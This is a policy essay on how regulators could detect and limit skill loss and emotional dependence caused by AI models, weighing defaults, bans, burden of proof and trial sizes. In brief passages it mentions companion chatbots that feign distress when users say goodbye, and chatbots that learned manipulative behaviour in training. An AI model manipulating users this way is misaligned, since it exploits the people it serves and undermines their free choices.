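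Laws that limit working hours rest partly on the same reasoning. Requiring employers to set aside practice time would therefore give many workers something they want. Making the assistant slower for everyone might also relieve the pressure, but it would slow down people who don't need to practise.

Emotional dependence further weakens the case for leaving adults alone, because when people cannot stop using a chatbot without marked distress, their continued use reflects more than preference. Even then, the law should make companion chatbots easier to leave rather than take them away, since many adults grieved when they lost access to GPT-4o.

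### Is deskilling a structural problem?

*AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) argues that individual adults cannot solve deskilling by using AI more virtuously. Ferdman, a philosopher, starts from the view that a good life consists partly in developing and exercising certain human capacities well, including reasoning, caring for others, creating things and exerting one's will. On this view, losing a capacity makes a life worse even if nothing else goes wrong, much as reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter lacks the value of climbing it.

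People develop these capacities through long practice, usually alongside others who value them. What they practise depends heavily on what their surroundings encourage, as a library encourages reading. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it narrows these opportunities, and she is most concerned when it also discourages people from making up for the lost practice elsewhere. Resisting such an environment takes willpower, which is itself one of the capacities that weaken without exercise. She borrows another philosopher's phrase to say that only "virtuous superheroes" could be expected to resist.

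Ferdman's main example is an AI assistant that plans its user's life. Someone who asks it for a daily schedule, a career plan and a way to settle a quarrel gets used to following plans instead of making their own. Unlike a good mentor, who eventually steps back, the assistant is always available. Users could ask it to make them less dependent, but she expects few ordinary people to do so.

Her claim about surroundings is convincing, and it does not depend on her view of the good life. It fits the Maryland trial, where most instructors left the assistant's guiding mode off. It also explains why advice to "use AI responsibly" will achieve little in a workplace that rewards speed.

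Ferdman's view of the good life is a much weaker basis for law. She holds that following a tool's plan is worth less than forming one's own, even if the plan is good and fully fits the person's values. A single parent with two jobs might reply that planning the week is drudgery. A government that enforced Ferdman's view would be taking sides on how that parent should live. A defender could answer that people can't choose any way of life without the ability to reason. That is a good reason to protect reasoning, but it hardly applies to planning meals.

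The argument also does not justify protecting Malouf. Ferdman distinguishes core capacities from particular skills, and accepts that losing a skill such as basket-weaving or coding may be harmless. Malouf would have to show that losing fluency in code had also damaged a broader ability to reason. No study has established that effect, and core capacities are harder to test than particular skills.

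Ferdman's standard would also be hard for a regulator to apply, because she is concerned with the cumulative effect of many tools. She accepts that an assistant is not capacity-hostile if it frees people to exercise their capacities in other activities. To judge whether it does, an inspector would have to know how a user spends the rest of the week, and few people would want a regulator to collect that information.

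In a talk abstract, Ferdman calls for a political morality that "regulates against" capacity-hostile AI environments, but her article does not draft a rule. In the article, she suggests designing assistants to encourage users to disengage, setting time limits, and no longer marketing assistants as all-purpose helpers. She also recommends public libraries and community centres, where people do things together. These public spaces are the easiest of her remedies to defend, because a government can pay for them without restricting anyone's assistant.

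### Disclosure, settings, defaults and bans

The mildest measure is disclosure, in which a developer publishes how well people work unaided after using its assistant. ITIF expects most users to ignore warning labels, as they do cookie banners, and it is probably right. But an employer choosing an assistant for 500 staff has more reason to read a test result than an individual has to read a warning.

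A learning mode that is easy to find would not inconvenience other users, but it would reach only people who look for it. A default that users can leave also reaches people who never choose a setting. Giving hints first could be a reasonable default on a language course for adults, but it would mostly get in the way on a general assistant. Any such default should let people opt out permanently, so that the programmer with the injured hand does not have to switch it off every day.

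A ban takes the choice away, so it needs the strongest justification. Bans are appropriate for deceptive practices that nobody would knowingly choose, such as a companion chatbot pretending to suffer when its user says goodbye, because banning deception makes adults' choices freer.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises opt-outs for leaving users to protect themselves. The criticism concerns Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but mostly just requires an off switch. The European Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

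Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted people to opt in to such features. Because the figure leaves out respondents who didn't support EU action, it is weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants. Domínguez de Olazábal gives a more persuasive, practical warning that companies may make the controls as tiresome as cookie banners, and that industry may then use people's frustration to argue for weaker rules.

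The complaint is valid for features that users never asked for, such as streaks or an assistant's offer to do more at the end of every answer. It applies less well to instant answers. If a coding assistant wrote code only after its user opted in, nearly everyone would opt in on the first day. The proposal would ban ten deceptive practices outright, rather than rely on an off switch, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

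### Would the person endorse it on reflection?

AI companies have published their own standards for acceptable reliance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and defines acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

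This test avoids much of the objection to paternalism because it relies on the person's own values rather than an official's. But the model still has to predict what the person would conclude.

OpenAI gives its models a more limited role. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises the company's guidance around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI tells the model to help users reflect when appropriate, for instance if they might regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

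Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The same complaint seems to apply to the angry email. A harder case is an engineer who asks for a four-hundredth bug fix and has never mentioned wanting to learn.

A regulator would struggle to turn reflective endorsement into a legal test, because whether users endorse their reliance depends on when they are asked. Malouf might have endorsed his reliance before the coding test, rejected it the next morning, and endorsed it again a year later in a job where nobody writes code by hand. People who have lost a skill may also endorse their reliance because working without AI has become so unpleasant, so a product might pass the test more easily if it made its users more dependent.

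Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, while judgement adapts better to unexpected cases. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, which is reasonable for a model that can read the whole conversation, but a company facing a fine needs to know in advance what the law forbids. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend anchoring the constitution's undefined ethical terms in human rights law. That might clarify some of them, but no human rights treaty specifies how much debugging an engineer should do without AI.

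A regulator could try holding companies to their published standards. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that publishing them gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". But both companies admit that their models do not always behave as described, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a lapse was a broken promise. If courts treated the standards as promises, companies would have a reason to write vaguer ones.

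A narrower rule could apply only when users have told the product which skills they want to keep. If an adult tells an assistant that she wants to keep up her debugging, it should help her practise until she changes her mind. An inspector could open an account, express that wish, and return the next day with an error message to see whether the assistant explained the error or just fixed it. The rule would not affect users who never expressed such a wish, and those who rely on the assistant because of a disability would not have to explain why.

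## What evidence would a regulator need, and how could it be gathered?

To find out whether a chatbot weakens its users' skills, a regulator needs to test people without the chatbot, some weeks after they last practised with it, and compare them with similar people who practised another way. A large company could run such a test within a school year. A regulator can reasonably open an inquiry before then, because that takes much weaker evidence than banning a feature.

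### Matching the evidence to the power

| Power | Enough evidence | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Complaints, or hands-on tests that suggest a problem | The company spends time answering questions |
| Require an assessment | A short experiment showing a loss with a similar product, and many users at risk | The company pays for a study that finds nothing |
| Change a default | A randomised trial in which another design left people better at the task without AI | Users have to change the setting back |
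| Ban a feature | Several trials with delayed tests, and evidence that a new default would not be enough | Everyone loses something useful |

A few weeks of testing may give a regulator enough evidence to justify an inquiry. A law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris worked with the European consumer organisation BEUC to test Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI for BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). Such tests can't show how many users become dependent, but they show how the apps behave, which is enough reason to request the companies' records. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services found documented harms that correlated with chatbot use, but only limited scientific evidence on minors. Those findings justify making companies investigate, but they are a weak basis for a ban. A regulator could still ban deceptive features on such evidence, because users lose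 nothing if a banned feature turns out to be harmless.

The wording of the law also determines which evidence counts. Galissaire explains that the proposed KIDS Act would forbid designs on social media and video platforms that are "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive use by minors. A regulator could therefore rely on either an internal memo showing intent or a measured effect. Goutbeek (2026) points out in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that intent is much harder to prove when a chatbot has picked up manipulative behaviour in training. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities avoids this problem because it covers "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. A law on lost skills should also cover effects, since presumably no developer intends pupils to be bad at algebra.

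### If companies have to show safety first

Evidence on how years of AI use affect people is nearly always inconclusive, so the outcome of a dispute will usually depend on which side has the burden of proof.

*Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that European regulators currently have to show that a platform causes harm. In July 2026 the European Commission's expert panel on child safety online recommended that companies, including makers of AI companions, instead have to show that their services are safe. A service that children are likely to use would need certification before it entered the market. Until a company had shown that its service is safe, its access to children under 13 would be restricted, with exceptions for parental supervision and for education, which might well cover a homework chatbot.

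Reversing the burden of proof would change which studies companies want to run. Suppose a company tests its homework chatbot on 100 pupils, giving it to half of them, and finds no difference in their later scores. With so few pupils, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.39 standard deviations to a gain of the same size. Under the present burden, this result helps the company, and so does running no study at all. If the company had to show safety, the result wouldn't help, because it doesn't rule out a serious loss, so the company would want a larger trial.

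No trial can prove that a product does no harm, so the regulator has to decide how large a loss it will tolerate. Otherwise, each company would choose its own standard. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026), more than 140 organisations and experts asked the EU to define the minimum standards a service must meet to count as safe at each age. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* asks what criteria the Commission would use to identify problematic platforms.

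Specific rules somewhat reduce the evidence a regulator needs. If a law forbids autoplay for minors, the regulator only has to show that the video started by itself. A senior European Commission official said in September that a list of dos and don'ts could speed up enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*).

Requiring companies to carry the full burden of proof before launch would not work for lost skills, because nobody can show by then what a year of use will do. The regulator would have to keep every new AI tutor off the market, including the good ones, or certify products on a few weeks' evidence. A limited release is a sensible compromise. The company would offer the product to a few thousand pupils, test them, and expand the release once the results met the standard.

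### What to measure

For a homework chatbot, a usable outcome is a pupil's score on unfamiliar problems, solved without AI under supervision, at least four weeks after the last practice session. The problems have to be unfamiliar because a pupil may remember an answer without understanding the method. The test has to be supervised because some people will use AI even when told not to, as a third of the control group did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot.

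Waiting four weeks before the test helps separate effects on learning from effects on mood. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so some of the gap they found may reflect annoyance or a sudden reluctance to make an effort. Those feelings should fade within a month, but people still won't know a method they never learned. The choice of four weeks is a judgement rather than a scientific threshold. A further test several months later would show whether pupils catch up.

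A regulator can find out whether a chatbot does harm by comparing it with a textbook. Before changing a default, the regulator also needs to know whether the company could prevent the harm, which it can test by comparing the chatbot with a version that gives hints. Bastani and colleagues made both comparisons in Turkey, which makes their experiment useful for drafting rules.

For a coding assistant, the equivalent test is whether users can find errors that researchers have planted in unfamiliar code. For a companion chatbot, researchers could measure users' distress and contact with other people during two weeks without it. In each case, the company should announce in advance which outcome it will measure and include everyone it assigned in the results, even those who dropped out.

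### Four ways to study it

A randomised trial gives the clearest evidence of causation, because chance decides which users get which design. Long trials are hard to run, though, because few people would agree to avoid AI for five years, and many who did agree would use it anyway.

Companies often release a new feature to some users before others. If they choose the early users at random, the staged release is a randomised trial and costs little extra. If they release it country by country, researchers can only compare trends, and a change caused by one country's exam season may look like an effect of the feature. Governments waste similar opportunities. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s took effect nationwide in December 2025, which left no comparison group of Australians the same age. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026) cites a study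 in which as many as 85% of young people got around the ban, so even a comparison with another country would reveal little about how young people fare without social media.

In a withdrawal test, researchers take the AI away and see how well people manage without it. Most existing tests last minutes. Testing people repeatedly over several weeks would show whether their skills recover. Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning, which is harmless when people are solving fraction problems but unacceptable when they confide in a companion every night, or when a doctor is using detection software during a real colonoscopy. Doctors could be tested on recorded cases instead.

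Cohort studies follow the same people for years without controlling what they use. They can detect slow effects and show who is most at risk, but heavy users differ from light users in many other ways, so it is hard to tell whether the product caused a difference between them. The best plan is to start with a randomised trial and keep following both groups after it ends.

### The dispute over social media

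Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and very large surveys have not settled it. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that this figure combined television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link was stronger for girls who used social media heavily.

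Part of the argument was about what counts as a small effect. In a trial with two equal groups, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations explains only about 0.25% of the variation in scores, but a loss of that size could matter if it affected millions of pupils. It was harder to establish cause, since teenagers may go online because they are unhappy. Surveying another 100,000 teenagers would make the estimated correlation more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the unhappiness or the time online came first.

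Experiments could have helped much more, but they came late and mostly recruited adults. In one, researchers paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, and they reported slightly better well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Social media companies could have run larger experiments at any time. In filings made public in November 2025, US school districts suing Meta allege that the company ended an internal study after people who left Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed and lonely. Meta says the study's method was flawed.

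Regulators should require randomised trials of AI products early, because over half of US teenagers already use chatbots for schoolwork and it will soon be difficult to find a comparison group that doesn't. Later trials will still be able to compare two designs of a product. Regulators should also require public registration of each trial before it starts, so that a company cannot hide an unfavourable result.

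### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a regulator wants to detect a loss of 0.1 standard deviations. That would be about 3.4 percentage points on the final problems in Liu and colleagues' larger fractions experiment. The loss is small for one pupil, but a year of Khan Academy with its AI tutor raised average scores in Tennessee by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

Even if a product has no effect, two groups will differ a little by chance. With *n* people in each group, the typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

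Researchers who test at the 5% level accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when none exists. They therefore announce an effect only if the measured gap is at least 1.96 standard errors.

A study with 80% power detects a real loss of the chosen size four times out of five. For that, the true loss must be 2.80 standard errors, which is the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance plus 0.84 so that only one result in five falls below the threshold.

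The loss of 0.1 must therefore equal 2.80 × √(2/*n*), so *n* is 2 × (2.80 ÷ 0.1)², or about 1,570 people per group. A company that instead had to show that any loss was smaller than 0.1 would need the same number if its product in fact did no harm.

This calculation assumes that researchers assign each pupil separately. In schools it is usually better to assign whole classes, because classmates share answers and a teacher can't easily run two lessons at once. But pupils in the same class have the same teacher and tend to get similar scores, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 pupils from different classes. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15, researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15, or 4.6, so each group needs about 7,200 pupils in 289 classes.

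If an earlier test correlates at 0.7 with the final one, adjusting for it roughly halves the 1,570 people needed per group. Low use increases the required number by much more. In the Maryland trial, only about 15% of students with access opened the assistant. If only those students lost 0.1 standard deviations, the average loss across all students with access would be 0.015, and a trial would need about 70,000 people per group to detect it.

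Many existing studies are too small to give a regulator the evidence it needs. Liu and colleagues' larger fractions experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, could reliably detect only losses of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. The UK is piloting social media bans, digital curfews and app time limits in the homes of 300 teenagers, according to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*. Even if split into just two equal groups, a trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 standard deviations or more. The pilot may still show whether families can live with the rules.

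Universities could afford to pay participants in larger short trials. Liu and colleagues paid each person $3.40 for about 15 minutes on an artificial task, so 3,140 people would cost less than $11,000. But a university cannot change ChatGPT's default for real pupils, keep it changed for a term and see what they ask. OpenAI can do all of this, and its European users far outnumber the 14,400 pupils that even the trial with whole classes would need. A company would find the supervised test difficult to run, because a pupil at home can open another chatbot. Schools or exam boards would have to run it, which would also prevent the company from assessing its own product.

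### What usage logs can show

Companies already count minutes and collect ratings, but neither measures skill. Ru gives the example of two people who have identical usage figures because each asks an AI for help ten times, though one asks it to polish sentences and the other to produce the central argument. Usage figures would also miss the change if someone misled by a serious error started checking every answer but used the AI as much as before, as may happen. Ratings are unreliable too, since the pupils in Turkey did not notice they had learned less.

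Other signals look more promising. A company could count how often a pupil asks for a full solution before attempting the problem, or repeats a mistake the chatbot explained a week earlier. The logs seem trustworthy, at least in a controlled study. 84% of the people who told Liu and colleagues they had not used the assistant had sent it no messages.

Before a regulator relies on such a signal, a trial should show that it predicts unaided scores, and that design changes which improve the signal also improve the scores. The second check is needed because improving a predictor doesn't always improve the outcome. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because these heartbeats predicted death. A randomised trial then found that some of the drugs increased deaths. Similarly, a homework company could reduce requests for full solutions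 by making pupils type something first, but this might not improve their unaided scores, because pupils would type nonsense.

Goutbeek proposes an independent body to test AI companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars and published star ratings since 1997. Euro NCAP's ratings reflect real safety, since five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries in actual crashes than two-star cars. This kind of testing suits behaviour that a tester can provoke, such as a companion's pleas when a user says goodbye, but not the loss of skills such as algebra, because a simulated pupil has no real skills to lose.

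### Data, privacy and changing models

Researchers who obtain chat logs under the Digital Services Act still need each pupil's exam results and a way to link them to that pupil's chats. The same account may also hold private details about family or health. To protect these, volunteers could download their own chats and hand over only those about schoolwork, though volunteers may not be typical pupils. Alternatively, the company could classify participants' chats on its own computers and release only the number in each category. An auditor could check the classification on a sample from participants who consent.

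A company may also replace its model several times during a two-year study, and if it keeps participants on the old one, it will be testing a product nobody else uses. It should instead run both designs at the same time on the current model, so that updates affect both groups. A result about hints and full answers is also likely to stay useful longer than a result about one model. Goutbeek adds that a chatbot's safety may vary across the EU's 24 official languages, so a trial in English alone would not be enough.

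Goutbeek also argues that EU law blocks some of the most important research. He says that anyone studying a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to classify it as a medical device, which requires registration and approval, even though the same patients can freely use it at home. This claim is probably too broad. EU law defines a medical device mainly by whether its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so a trial of ChatGPT as a treatment for depression could trigger the rules, but a study that only observes how patients already use it should not. Goutbeek's proposal to exempt such research is still worthwhile, because uncertainty about the rules may deter a cautious ethics committee. Tests of skills such as algebra or debugging don't raise this problem.

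### Monitoring after release

Companies usually test a new medicine on at most a few thousand people before approval, so they must keep collecting reports of harm afterwards, and regulators can order further studies. Chatbots need similar monitoring because trials miss rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, so a trial group of 1,570 would include only two or three such people.

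User reports would help identify emotional dependence, which people or their families often notice. They would be almost useless for identifying lost skills, because users often don't notice the loss. The company would have to look for it, for example by keeping a random 1% of pupils' accounts on a different default setting and testing samples from both groups every year.

Regulators should also measure outcomes, even when the results are embarrassing. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords committee examining the UK's Online Safety Act, said in November 2026 that Ofcom had found no clear difference in how much harmful content children saw, nine months after companies became legally required to protect them. A regulator that had only counted completed risk assessments would probably have reported success. Ofcom had no comparison group, however, so it can't tell whether exposure would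 otherwise have risen.

### A minimum evidence file

A regulator could require a large provider to keep the following file for each product that many pupils use.

| Document | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Users and tasks | Estimated users by age, and how often they ask for complete solutions |
| Design record | Current defaults, the alternatives the company tested, and the results |
| Trial plan | Outcome, comparison group, sample size and largest tolerable loss, registered before the trial |
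| Trial results | Unaided scores for everyone assigned, after a delay, with margins of error and separate results for weaker pupils |
| Log signals | Evidence that each signal tracks unaided scores |
| Change log | Every major change to the model or defaults, and whether the company repeated the test |
| Harm reports | Complaints, what the company did about them, and results of yearly monitoring |

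The company should also let independent researchers reanalyse the trial data in a secure setting. It could supply the first two documents within weeks, because it needs most of that information to run the product. The trial would take about a school year. A start-up with 10,000 users could not afford a trial, so if it adopts the same default as a larger company, it should be able to rely on that company's results.
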